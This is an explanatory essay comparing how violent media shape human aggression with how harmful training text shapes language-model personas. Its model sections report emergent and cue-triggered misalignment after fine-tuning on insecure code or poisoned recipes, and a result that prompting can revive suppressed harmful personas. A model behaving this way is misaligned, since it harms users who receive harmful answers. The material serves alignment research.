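# Stable human selves and context-conditioned model personas: how exposure to harmful text takes effect

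## Two pictures of how exposure takes effect

Psychologists have studied for decades whether violent films, games and books make people more aggressive. Researchers who work on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now study whether harmful text changes how a model behaves and how far the change spreads. People are exposed to content when they see or read it, while a model is exposed when it is trained on the content or when the content appears in its prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies when the model runs.

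The fields differ over what exposure changes. The leading theory of media violence assumes that each person has one personality that lasts across situations. Many AI researchers think that a model stores many characters and that the prompt strongly influences which one answers.

Suppose a ten-year-old reads a short story in which a boy ends a quarrel with a knife, and the same story is in a language model's training data. Evidence about the child is limited, because hundreds of studies of media violence have dealt with screens and few have dealt with literature, as Stockdale and Coyne noted in *Read anything mean lately?*. In *Backbiting and bloodshed in books*, Coyne, Ridge and colleagues (2012) gave participants a story with either physical aggression or relational aggression (harm through means such as gossip and exclusion), and then a task that measured aggression. Readers of the physically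 aggressive story were more physically aggressive than the other group, and in a second study readers of the relationally aggressive story were more relationally aggressive. Since both groups read something aggressive, the comparison shows that the kind of aggression in a story matters, but not how either group would compare with readers of a peaceful story.

One story is unlikely to have a lasting effect. In their General Aggression Model, Anderson and Bushman (2002) theorize that violent media and other experiences build lasting knowledge structures (learned schemas, beliefs and scripts) that make a person more aggressive. In *Human Aggression*, they describe a child who has watched several thousand disputes on television end with a gun and now has a ready script for disputes of every sort.

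The knife story is one of a vast number of documents the model is trained on, and the only purpose of training on it is to make the model better at predicting text. The effect on the model's later behaviour depends on how the training works.

### How a language model acquires characters

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. In pretraining, the first training stage, developers run it over a very large body of text. At each point, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows more probable. The penalty for a poor prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models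 for Human Simulation* that, with enough representative data, a model that minimises this penalty comes close to reproducing the full distribution of what people write in a given context.

The penalty does not favour kind text over cruel text. To do well on the knife story, the model has to predict what an angry boy says and what his frightened victim says back, which requires some working representation of both characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a milder example in *The Persona Selection Model*, in which a pretrained model continues a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from David. He secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. A persona is a character that a model can enact in this way, with its own traits, beliefs and manner. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a version of the same account written for general readers, compares discussing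 a persona's psychology to discussing Hamlet's, which makes sense even though Hamlet is not real.

A model fresh from pretraining has no fixed role. It will continue a horror story from its opening, or write an expert's next answer from a transcript of the expert answering questions. Marks and colleagues mention that an early method for making such a model act as an assistant was to put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant in the prompt, before the user's question. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its influence ends when the text is removed.

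Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, does alter those numbers. Developers use it, together with other later training, to make the model answer users as one helpful character by default, called the Assistant persona. According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model many personas, and later training elicits and refines the Assistant.

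### The two formulas

The single-disposition picture fits in one line:

p(act | s) = f(d, s)

Here p stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given", and s is the situation. The disposition d is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across situations, in this case aggressively, and f is whatever rule turns d and s into the probability of an aggressive act. Repeated exposure raises d. Because the same d applies in every situation, a child whose d has risen is more likely to lash out at school, at home and on the football pitch. The situation still matters a great deal. Anderson and Bushman contrast a church service, which offers little opportunity for aggression, with a country-and-western bar on a Saturday night.

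A story can also act through s. Anderson and Bushman distinguish the brief activation of an aggressive idea from the chronic accessibility that comes with frequent repetition. A person who has just read a violent story is in a different situation from one who has not, so the short-term results of Coyne and colleagues can be explained without any change in d. The distinction roughly parallels the one in models between the temporary effect of text in the prompt and the lasting effect of training.

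The persona-mixture picture has a longer formula:

p(answer | prompt) = Σₖ p(k | prompt) × p(answer | k, prompt)

Here k labels the personas, and Σₖ means the sum over all of them. The factor p(k | prompt) is the weight of persona k, the probability that it is the one answering this prompt. The weights for any one prompt add up to 1. The factor p(answer | k, prompt) is the probability that persona k gives this answer if it is the one answering. Kang and colleagues describe the same calculation as first drawing a speaker who suits the context and then drawing what that speaker says.

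The idea has been in use for some years. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, wrote a model as a weighted sum of well-behaved and ill-behaved components, and Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, arrived at nearly the formula above. Choi and Li also split the weight in two with Bayes' rule:

p(k | prompt) = p(k) × p(prompt | k) / p(prompt)

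The term p(k) is the weight a persona has before any prompt. The fraction measures how much better the prompt fits that persona than it fits the model's text in general. The model may therefore answer as a particular persona because that persona's weight was already high or because something in the prompt points to it.

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, call the mixture's two factors persona selection and persona realization. They say the formula describes the model's overall behaviour and does not require two separate modules inside it. A more serious reservation is that a sum of this form always exists, because anyone can sort a model's outputs into groups and call each group a persona. Wolf and colleagues accept this and prove their results only for components that differ enough to tell apart. The mixture is informative only if the same few personas, with recognisable traits,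 appear across very different prompts.

### Where training can leave its mark

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

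In the mixture, training can produce a result of this kind by changing what a persona is like, which persona is the default, or which cues call up which persona. A toy model with two personas, the Assistant and a villain like the one in the knife story, shows how much it matters which of these changes. The numbers are invented. At the start, the villain has 1% of the weight on every prompt and gives a harmful answer half the time, while the Assistant never gives one.

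| What training changes | Harmful answers, ordinary questions | Harmful answers, questions about fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The villain is harmful 90% of the time | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| The Assistant is harmful 20% of the time | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| The villain has 40% of the weight on every prompt | 20% | 20% |
| The villain has 40% of the weight on fishing prompts only | 0.5% | 20% |

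Making a villain character more vicious makes almost no difference to a user who asks for a recipe, because the model so rarely answers as the villain. If the knife story in the pretraining data works like this, the model learns to portray a character better and its ordinary behavior barely changes. Training the model to give harmful answers to users is more likely to affect the Assistant or the default, because the harmful text then appears where the Assistant's replies normally go. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports a difference of this kind. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs made from the same content did. However, the pairs were synthetic, so they differed from the documents in more than format.

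The fishing row also has a real counterpart. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Only some of these changes look like a change in the self. If the Assistant itself becomes worse, or the villain often answers by default, harmful answers appear whatever the topic, much as a higher d would show in every situation. If the villain becomes nastier but seldom answers, the model is more like an actor who has learned a new part. If the model learns to answer as the villain when the topic is fishing, the change resembles a disposition even less, because the model behaves as before on other topics.

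The two formulas can also converge. Kang and colleagues argue that the later training of chat models makes the speaker's personality largely independent of context. If the Assistant has nearly all the weight on nearly every prompt, the sum shrinks to a single term, p(answer | Assistant, prompt), which has the same form as f(d, s), with one fixed character responding to every input. A chat model may thus behave like a single self because training has suppressed its other personas without removing them. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any behaviour whose probability is above zero can be brought back by some prompt, and more reliably by longer ones, which implies that the convergence is never quite complete.

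Harmful training may also damage the model's whole stock of personas. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) distinguish a shift in the Assistant, which leaves the other personas intact, from a collapse in which the model's personas become cruder and less stable. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code raised the share of answers at the ends of the rating scale from 19% to 73%. Fine-tuning on secure code, which is harmless, raised it to 48%, an increase more than half as large. In terms of the mixture, p(answer | k, prompt) becomes coarser for many values of k at once, and the model gains neither a new self nor a larger repertoire.

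### What each picture predicts

Nobody can read d or the weights directly off a person or a model's answers. Three things that researchers can measure bear on them.

| | Single disposition | Persona mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Breadth:** does the change reach unrelated topics? | Yes, though some situations hold it in check | Yes if the Assistant or the default has changed; hardly at all if only a rarely used persona has |
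| **Cue-dependence:** does it need a reminder of the training data? | No, though a reminder may strengthen it | Yes if training has tied a persona to certain cues; otherwise no |
| **Coherence:** do acts, self-description and beliefs change together? | Yes, since all of them draw on one personality | Yes if a different persona has taken over; not necessarily if the Assistant has picked up a bad habit |

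Every prediction in the mixture column is conditional. This flexibility is a weakness as well as a strength, since a theory that can accommodate every result gains little support from any one of them. A broad, coherent change that needs no cue fits both columns. The single-disposition picture makes riskier predictions, and a change that disappears once the reminder is gone is strong evidence against it. The basic test for breadth and cue-dependence is to ask the fine-tuned model about topics far from its training data, then ask again with some feature of that data in the prompt.

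Anderson and Bushman expect long exposure to violent media to make a person's outlook, attitudes, beliefs and behaviour all more aggressive. For language models, by contrast, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent a persona produced by fine-tuning will be.

The toy model suggests one way to test this. Two of its rows give about 20% harmful answers on every topic, so counting harmful answers to separate questions cannot distinguish them. They differ in longer conversations, where the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt for its later ones. In the row where the villain has 40% of the weight, only the villain can give a harmful answer, so after the first one the villain's weight rises to 100% for the rest of the conversation, and the next answer is harmful half the time. In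 the row where the Assistant itself has become harmful in a fifth of its answers, a first harmful answer is only weak evidence of which persona is answering, and the chance of a second is still about 21%.

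## Media-effects research: repeated exposure changes one personality

The theory that violent media alter a lasting disposition draws on a simpler finding, that young children copy aggression they have only watched.

### Learning an act and performing it

*Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961) reports an experiment with 36 boys and 36 girls at Stanford University's nursery school, averaging a little over four years old. The researchers divided the children into three equal groups, matched on how aggressive the children already were at nursery. One group spent ten minutes in a room where an adult attacked a Bobo doll, a large inflatable figure. The adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit it on the head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room. The second group watched an adult play quietly with construction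 toys, and the third saw no adult.

The test took place in a different room, away from the main nursery building and without the adult. On the way there, the experimenter mildly provoked every child by offering attractive toys and then reserving them for other children. Observers behind a one-way mirror scored 20 minutes of play. Among children who had watched a man attack the doll, boys averaged 25.8 for copied physical attacks and girls averaged 7.2. Among children who had seen no adult, boys averaged 2.0 and girls averaged 1.2.

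The children carried the particular acts they had seen into the new room more clearly than they carried over aggression in general. The groups did not differ in how often they simply punched the doll or played aggressively with toy guns. Children who had watched the violent adult committed more aggressive acts of their own invention than those who had watched the quiet one, but not significantly more than those who had seen no adult. Anderson and Bushman also define aggression as behaviour meant to harm another individual who wants to avoid the harm, and hitting a doll does not meet that definition. The experiment is good evidence that children pick up acts by watching and will perform them somewhere else, but much weaker evidence that watching makes them hostile to people.

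UTEP's teaching page *Albert Bandura* describes a further experiment that Bandura published in 1965. Children watched an adult attack the doll and then receive a reward, a punishment or neither. Those who had seen the adult punished copied fewer of the attacks when left alone with the doll. The experimenter then offered stickers and juice for every act the children could reproduce, and the difference disappeared. All three groups had learned the attacks equally well, but seeing the punishment had discouraged one group from copying them.

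Bandura distinguished between acquiring a behaviour and performing it. A child can remember an aggressive act for a long time without becoming more aggressive. A theory that exposure changes personality therefore has to explain how people come to regularly perform the acts they remember.

### A single episode in the General Aggression Model

Anderson and Bushman designed the General Aggression Model to unite several narrower theories, including Bandura's social learning theory. Its basic unit is the episode, one cycle of a social encounter.

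An episode begins with the person's traits, beliefs, values, goals and scripts, and with the situation, which may contain an insult, a frustration, pain, uncomfortable heat or an object associated with violence. In one experiment, angered participants behaved more aggressively with guns in the room than with badminton racquets.

These inputs shape the person's internal state through thoughts, feelings and physical arousal, which also influence one another. For example, hostile thoughts make hostile feelings more likely, and someone still physically aroused from exercise may mistake that arousal for anger when provoked.

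The person then interprets what has happened. Anderson and Bushman give the example of being bumped by a stranger in a crowded room. Someone already thinking aggressive thoughts will probably take the bump as an attack, while someone who has been thinking about the crowd will probably take it as an accident. This immediate appraisal is automatic. A person with enough time and mental capacity may reconsider it if it seems both important and unsatisfying. Reconsidering does not always calm people down, since it can also bring old wrongs to mind. People who do not reconsider act on impulse. The action changes the encounter, and the outcome affects the next episode.

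Nothing so far requires a lasting change in anyone, since a violent film can affect an episode simply as part of the situation.

### How episodes build a personality

The lasting change comes from repetition. In script theory, which the psychologist L. Rowell Huesmann developed and Anderson and Bushman adopt, a script describes how a kind of situation unfolds and what to do in it. A person picks a script that seems to fit the situation and takes on a role in it. Each rehearsal, including watching someone else act out the script, strengthens the links among its parts and adds links to other ideas. A script that has been rehearsed often, such as settling disputes with guns, therefore comes to mind more easily and in response to more things.

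Knowledge structures also influence perception. A child with well-practised schemas for insults and threats tends to see deliberate slights where none exist, so the aggressive script seems appropriate in more encounters. With enough practice, the child goes from perceiving a slight to hitting back with little thought.

Repeated exposure to violence can also weaken a person's emotional response to it, an effect called desensitization. Bartholow, Sestir and Davis (2005), in *Correlates and Consequences of Exposure to Video Game Violence*, cite experiments in which people who watched several violent films came to react less strongly to them, both emotionally and physically, and to rate them as less violent. If this weakened response extends to real suffering, it removes one of the things that hold people back from violence. In their own survey of 200 male undergraduates, those who played more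 violent games reported less concern for others (a correlation of −0.33) and more physical aggression (0.33). Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether the games had reduced the men's empathy or whether less empathetic men prefer such games.

Anderson and Bushman conclude that these processes together change the individual's personality. They write that "personality is the sum of a person's knowledge structures", so by this definition anyone who has acquired a set of well-practised aggressive scripts has a changed personality, however they later behave. The substantive claim is that the change will show in the person's behaviour from one situation to the next.

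The theory's claim assumes a single enduring person. That person brings the same store of knowledge structures to every episode, and Anderson and Bushman attribute the consistency of people's behaviour largely to their consistent use of these structures. They add that knowledge structures also affect which situations people seek out and avoid, which makes behaviour more consistent.

However, cues in the situation help determine which parts of the sum are active. Anderson and Bushman describe men who are prone to aggression against women who have provoked them, but not against men. The theory can accommodate such cases because a script or attitude may concern only one kind of person. It depends less on a single all-purpose disposition than the formula p(act | s) = f(d, s) suggests, and it predicts broad change only if rehearsal makes scripts generalise. Psychologists have long disputed whether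 people are so consistent across situations, in what is known as the person-situation debate.

### The reinforcing spiral

An aggressive child also changes the surroundings of later episodes. Anderson and Bushman expect the child to get along worse with teachers, parents and peaceful classmates, and to spend more time with aggressive peers.

Slater, Henry and colleagues (2003), in *Violent Media Content and Aggressiveness in Adolescents*, argue for a feedback loop in which aggressive youths seek out violent media, which make them more aggressive and lead them to seek out more. Critics of media-effects research had long objected that aggressive young people may simply like violent entertainment, and Slater and colleagues reply that both explanations can be true. They surveyed 2,550 students from 20 American middle schools up to four times over two years. Use of violent media predicted aggressiveness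 both in the same survey and in the next one. They report a link from aggressiveness to violent media use only within the same survey, so the evidence for that half of the loop is weaker.

A small calculation shows how much the loop could matter. Let d be a child's aggressive disposition and v the child's use of violent media, both measured in standard deviations from the average. (A child one standard deviation above average is higher than about 84% of children.)

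d next year = r × d + b × v

v = v₀ + c × d

Here r is the fraction of the disposition that lasts from one year to the next, and b is the amount a year of exposure adds. v₀ is the child's initial taste for violent media, and c is the strength of the feedback from disposition to taste. Suppose a child starts with an average disposition (d = 0) and a strong taste (v₀ = 1), and b is 0.1. The table shows d after ten years.

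| Disposition that lasts each year | No feedback (c = 0) | Feedback (c = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that feedback matters less than durability. A small yearly effect adds up to a large one only if the disposition hardly fades. In both rows, a child who keeps up the habit should differ more from other children after several years than after one, and researchers can check this.

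### How large the effect is

Researchers usually express the size of the effect as a correlation, which is 0 when exposure and aggression are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly. Slater and colleagues report that a separate review by Anderson and Bushman, covering 284 studies, found a correlation near 0.3 in laboratory experiments, just over 0.2 in field experiments and about 0.17 in studies that surveyed people once or followed them over time. Experiments are best at establishing cause, but they mostly measure behaviour soon after exposure, so the studies that followed people over time matter more for judging lasting change.

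Huesmann and colleagues (2003), in *Longitudinal relations between children's exposure to TV violence*, studied people who grew up in the 1970s and 1980s, comparing the violent television they watched between the ages of 6 and 10 with their aggression about 15 years later. The study used archival data on 450 people and interviews with 329. Those who had watched more violence as children were more aggressive as young adults. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) reports a similar link over 11 years. Boys whose parents had reported exposure to violent content at preschool age described themselves as more physically aggressive in adolescence. Because parents reported the exposure and the boys reported the behaviour, exaggeration by one informant cannot explain the link, but a difference between families that affects both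 viewing and aggression could.

Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*, pooled 24 video-game studies that followed more than 17,000 participants for between three months and four years. They adjusted for participants' initial aggression, which addresses the simplest form of the objection that aggressive children choose violent games. Exposure one standard deviation higher predicted later physical aggression 0.113 standard deviations higher. This figure comes from a fixed-effects analysis, which assumes that all the studies estimate the same underlying effect. That assumption is doubtful because the effect was largest among White participants and not significant among Hispanic participants, although this difference was not significant in the random-effects analysis, which lets the true effect vary between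 studies.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, reanalysed much of the same literature, covering 28 samples and about 21,000 young people, and found an overall effect of 0.059. They also scored each study on six good practices, such as using a standard measure of aggression, having someone other than the player rate the games' violence, and publishing the analysis plan in advance. Among studies that followed more of these practices, the effect was 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

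The last column of the next table converts each figure into the share of the more exposed half of young people who would fall in the more aggressive half. This share would be 50% if exposure had no effect. The conversion treats every figure as a simple correlation between two scores with bell-shaped distributions, so it is only rough for estimates that adjust for earlier aggression.

| Evidence | Effect size | More exposed half who are also in the more aggressive half |
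|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments in the review of 284 studies | about 0.3 | 60% |
| Follow-up studies in the same review | about 0.17 | 55% |
| Prescott and colleagues | 0.113 | 54% |
| Drummond and colleagues, all samples | 0.059 | 52% |
| Drummond and colleagues, studies with more good practices | 0.012 | 50.4% |

The two meta-analyses' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. Drummond and colleagues found an effect of 0.059, and they cite 0.078 as the main adjusted estimate of Prescott and colleagues. Much of the disagreement is over what an effect of that size means. Slater and colleagues argue that modest effects matter when nearly everyone is exposed. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance not to count a correlation below 0.10 as support for a meaningful relationship, because flaws in a study can easily produce one that small. They acknowledge that the threshold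 is contestable. One reviewer of their paper wanted about 0.04 and another wanted about 0.2.

The more persuasive evidence is that studies whose literature reviews cited no conflicting research had an average effect of 0.114, compared with 0.032 for the others. This suggests that researchers' expectations influenced some of the results. The length of the follow-up made little difference, and longer studies found slightly smaller effects. This counts against a steady accumulation, although it would be less surprising if many of the children had changed their gaming habits in the meantime. The comparison by good practices was exploratory, so the figure of 0.012 is less certain than the overall estimate.

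Some teenagers may also inflate the measured link by giving extreme answers to every survey question for fun, which makes them appear both to play very violent games and to behave very badly. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, avoided this problem by using separate sources. They asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds which games they played, took the violence of each game from official ratings, and asked a parent or carer about the teenager's conduct over the past month. Using an analysis plan they had registered in advance, they found no linear or curved relationship between the violence of the games and the teenagers' conduct.

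Przybylski and Weinstein's sample of about 1,000 teenagers was more than large enough to detect a correlation of 0.2, the size that earlier surveys had suggested, so their result is strong evidence against an effect that big. But a sample of that size would detect a correlation of 0.06 only about half the time, so the result does little to distinguish the small effect in the follow-up studies from no effect. They also controlled for the teenagers' self-rated trait aggression. If violent games affect behavior by making people more aggressive in general, as the General Aggression Model holds, this adjustment would remove part of the effect they were testing for.

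The evidence supports at most a small lasting effect of violent games, and some of that effect may be an artefact. Studies of childhood television find links over longer periods, but they cannot rule out every difference between the families of heavy and light viewers as the cause.

### Whether one disposition changes

The size of an effect doesn't show what has changed. Suppose one child becomes 5 percentage points more likely to respond aggressively at home, at school, on the football pitch and online, while another becomes 20 points more likely to do so on the pitch but no more likely elsewhere. Both have risen by an average of 5 points across the four settings. They could get the same score on a questionnaire about general aggression, even though only the first child's change fits the view that exposure alters a single disposition.

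Bucolo (2010), in *Violent video game exposure and physical aggression in adolescence*, directly tested whether violent games increase aggression by changing personality. If they do, trait aggression should account for at least part of the connection between violent games and later violence. It did when Bucolo compared students at a single point in time. Over 18 months, violent games still predicted more physical aggression, but trait aggression no longer explained a significant part of the connection. The longer-term result counts against the theory, but it comes from one doctoral dissertation that relied on students' own reports, and the effect appeared only among middle school students.

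Bartholow and colleagues tested for cue-dependence in a second study. Heavy players of violent games might use aggressive knowledge structures only right after a violent cue, or they might be more aggressive even without one. The researchers had 92 men from their survey play either a violent shooting game or a peaceful puzzle game for 20 minutes. Each man then competed in a reaction-time contest against a fictitious opponent and chose how loud and how long a blast of noise the opponent would hear after losing. The analysis excluded 16 men who suspected the deception.

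Men with little history of violent games gave harsher blasts after the violent game than after the puzzle. Men with a long history gave harsh blasts after either. Bartholow and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a general disposition, since the men with a long history didn't need a violent reminder to act harshly.

The first round of the contest, before the opponent had done anything to the player, complicates this reading. The men who had just played the violent game were already harsher, with an average score of 24.9 compared with 13.5 after the puzzle, but past exposure made no difference. The heavy players' extra aggression appeared only after the opponent began sending blasts, so they seem to have been more ready to retaliate, but not to attack unprovoked. A disposition to retaliate can still be lasting and general, and the theory expects one in people who are quick to see hostility,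 but it shows only when someone is provoked.

Before the experiment, the men had chosen for themselves which games to play, so those who were already quick to retaliate may have preferred violent ones. The noise task also leaves researchers largely free to choose how to score it. Przybylski and Weinstein report that more than 125 published papers had used the task and had calculated its scores in more than 155 ways.

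A better test would change people's exposure over a long period and then measure many parts of their character. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) did this in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, measuring participants' aggression, sexist attitudes, empathy, impulsivity and mental health before and after a long spell of violent gaming. A change in the whole personality should have appeared in several of these measures. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* (2021) lists the study among those that found no significant effect, and adds that some null results are to be expected when the typical effect is not large. That is a reasonable defence of a small effect, but it does less to defend a theory that outlook, attitudes and behaviour all change together.

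Evidence from more than one setting is scarce. Bandura and colleagues moved the children to a new room but measured the effect only there. Slater and colleagues used one questionnaire, Bucolo relied on self-reports, and Przybylski and Weinstein asked one carer about each teenager. Bartholow and colleagues combined a questionnaire about everyday life with a laboratory task, and Huesmann and colleagues combined archival data with interviews. These combinations cover more of a person's life, but neither study observed the same people in several settings to check whether exposure had raised their aggression in each. Drummond and colleagues gave studies credit for using more than one informant, such as a parent and a child, who may see different sides of the same behaviour, but did not compare effects between home, school and other settings.

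## How far human behaviour depends on the situation

Few studies of media violence have followed the same people from one setting to another, but psychologists studying other traits have done so since the 1920s. They found that people behave very differently in different settings. The contrast between a person with one lasting disposition and a model whose character depends on its prompt may therefore be exaggerated.

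### Low correlations between situations

In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp. He kept daily records of how outgoing each boy was in 21 situations, including how much of the time he talked at meals. If extraversion is a lasting disposition, a boy who is more outgoing than the others in one situation should be more outgoing in the rest. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14. This means that a boy in the more outgoing half in one situation had roughly a 54% chance of being in the more outgoing half in another, compared with 50% by chance. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recounts that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to switch to social psychology.

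Walter Mischel had reviewed decades of such studies in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. People's rank order on nearly every trait changed considerably between situations. The researchers had assumed that traits correspond directly to behaviour, so that a conscientious person would act more conscientiously than others almost everywhere. Mischel concluded that psychologists had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. Many of them read the book as an attack on the idea of personality, and the person-situation debate ran through the 1970s and early 1980s. Much of it concerned whether the person or the situation explains more of the variation in behaviour. Mischel came to think this question futile, because behaviour depends on what the situation means to the particular person.

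### Averages are steadier than single acts

The most widely accepted reply came from Seymour Epstein in 1979. As Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe it, the remedy is to average each person's behaviour over many situations, so that the peculiarities of each one cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected correlation R between two such averages, each taken over k situations:

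R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between single situations. Newcomb's figure of 0.14 gives these results, if any two situations are about equally related:

| Situations in each average | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.89 |

People can therefore differ dependably in how outgoing they are overall, even though nobody can predict much from a single lunch.

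In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions in everyday life, about 84 per person. Single responses were seldom very consistent from one situation to another, but each person's average tended to be both stable and consistent. William Fleeson reached a similar view of traits in 2001, finding that people vary widely from moment to moment around averages that hardly change.

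The arithmetic also affects how to interpret research on media violence. Under the same assumptions, behaviour in one situation correlates at only 0.37 (the square root of 0.14) with a person's long-run average. Suppose that aggression varies as much as extraversion did at Newcomb's camp, and that exposure correlates at 0.1 with a child's long-run aggression and affects behaviour only by raising that long-run level. Exposure would then correlate at about 0.04 with aggression in any one situation, so a study of a single setting could easily miss a real change in disposition. By the same reasoning, the correlations near 0.3 in laboratory experiments, which mostly use a single task, are too large to come from such a small change. They more likely reflect the immediate effect of the violent material.

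### "If... then..." profiles

Averaging treats the variation around a person's average as noise. Mischel and Shoda suspected that some of it belonged to the person. Their idea amounts to splitting behaviour into four parts:

behaviour = norm for the situation + person's average + person's own pattern + chance

If personality consists only of general dispositions, people have no individual patterns of response to particular situations. Everyone may be more aggressive when teased than when praised, and some children may be more aggressive than others overall, but any remaining variation should be random.

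Mischel and Shoda tested this with data from a six-week residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. To find situations that mattered to the children, the researchers had first asked campers and staff to describe particular children and noted the conditions they attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They chose five situations: a peer teases or threatens the child, an adult warns the child, an adult punishes the child with time out, a peer makes a friendly approach, and an adult praises the child.

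They scored each child's aggression in each situation against the norm for that situation. A score of 0 is average, and 1 is one standard deviation more aggressive. In the following example, which uses invented scores, two children have the same average score but opposite patterns across situations.

| Situation | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|
| Peer teases | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adult warns | 2.5 | −1.5 |
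| Adult punishes | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Peer approaches in a friendly way | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Adult praises | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

A teacher who often has to warn children would think A much more aggressive than B, while a classmate looking for someone to play with would have more trouble with B. Some real children at the camp showed similar patterns. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above the norm for verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below the norm when a peer made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive when a peer made a friendly approach and not particularly aggressive after a warning.

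The researchers tested whether such patterns were more than chance by dividing each child's encounters into two separate samples and comparing the profiles. If the patterns were only noise, the average correlation between the two profiles would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. With only the three unpleasant situations included, it was 0.48 for verbal aggression and 0.32 for physical aggression. A correlation of 0.47 suggests that about half of the variation that averaging would discard as noise is repeatable, at least among children in treatment at one camp.

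Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed observations of 63 college students. Students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious did not behave more consistently across different kinds of situation than the others. But their profiles, the patterns in how their behaviour varied with the situation, were stable, with an average correlation near 0.5. The other students' profiles were almost entirely unstable. People's sense of having one character may therefore come partly from varying with the situation in the same way each time.

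Mischel and Shoda's explanation is that each person has a stable network of beliefs, expectations, feelings, goals and ways of acting. Features of a situation activate some parts of the network, which then activate others. Different parts are active from hour to hour, but the links between parts stay much the same. Mischel's example is someone visiting family for the holidays, whose "self" around their mother differs from the one with their partner on the drive home.

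This account is closer to the persona mixture than to a single number d that applies in every situation. Exposure to violent films might strengthen one link, say from an adult's warning to a feeling of insult, without changing the rest of the network. The General Aggression Model allows for such a change, and Anderson and Bushman cite Mischel and Shoda on why people behave consistently. The disagreement is therefore a narrow one about how often a link learned in one kind of situation spreads to others.

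### Learning separately at home and outside

Judith Rich Harris thought that what people learn in one setting carries over to others much less than most psychologists assumed. In *Where Is the Child's Environment?*, Harris (1995) argues that children learn separately how to behave at home and outside it, because different behaviour is rewarded in each place. A display of emotion that parents accept may be ridiculed at school. The clearest case is a child of immigrants who speaks one language with her parents and another with her friends, and switches easily between them. Harris expects other behaviour, and the thoughts and feelings that go with it, to be tied to the setting in the same way.

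She also cites experiments in which babies learned to kick a foot to move a mobile. With the original cloth liner around the playpen, six-month-olds still remembered what to do two weeks later. If the experimenter swapped the liner's colours, the babies stared at the mobile as though they had never seen it, even a day after training. This is striking evidence about infants but weaker evidence about a ten-year-old who watches films. Even the nursery children in Bandura's experiment imitated the attacks in a different room from the one where they had seen them, although both rooms were outside the home.

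Harris uses the word "personas" for the selves that people adopt in different settings. She accepts that one person's personas resemble each other, but attributes this mainly to genes. A child brings a sociable temperament or an appealing smile into every setting, and people react to it similarly in each. In her account, what children learn stays tied to the setting where they learned it.

Her main evidence comes from twins and adopted siblings. Heredity generally accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in adult personality, and the home that siblings share accounts for 0% to 10%. A large effect of family viewing on adult personality would be hard to reconcile with these figures, because the shared home includes its television sets. The figures are compatible with a small effect, and the one that Prescott and colleagues found for violent games corresponds to only about 1% of the variation.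 Siblings may also watch and play different things, in which case the figure for the shared home would miss some of the effect.

According to Harris's theory, the media influence a child mainly through other children. If most of a group watches a programme, the group may build it into its games and its ideas of how to behave. If the theory is right, a boy's aggression at school should depend more on what his friends watch than on what he watches alone. Studies that record only each child's own viewing cannot test this.

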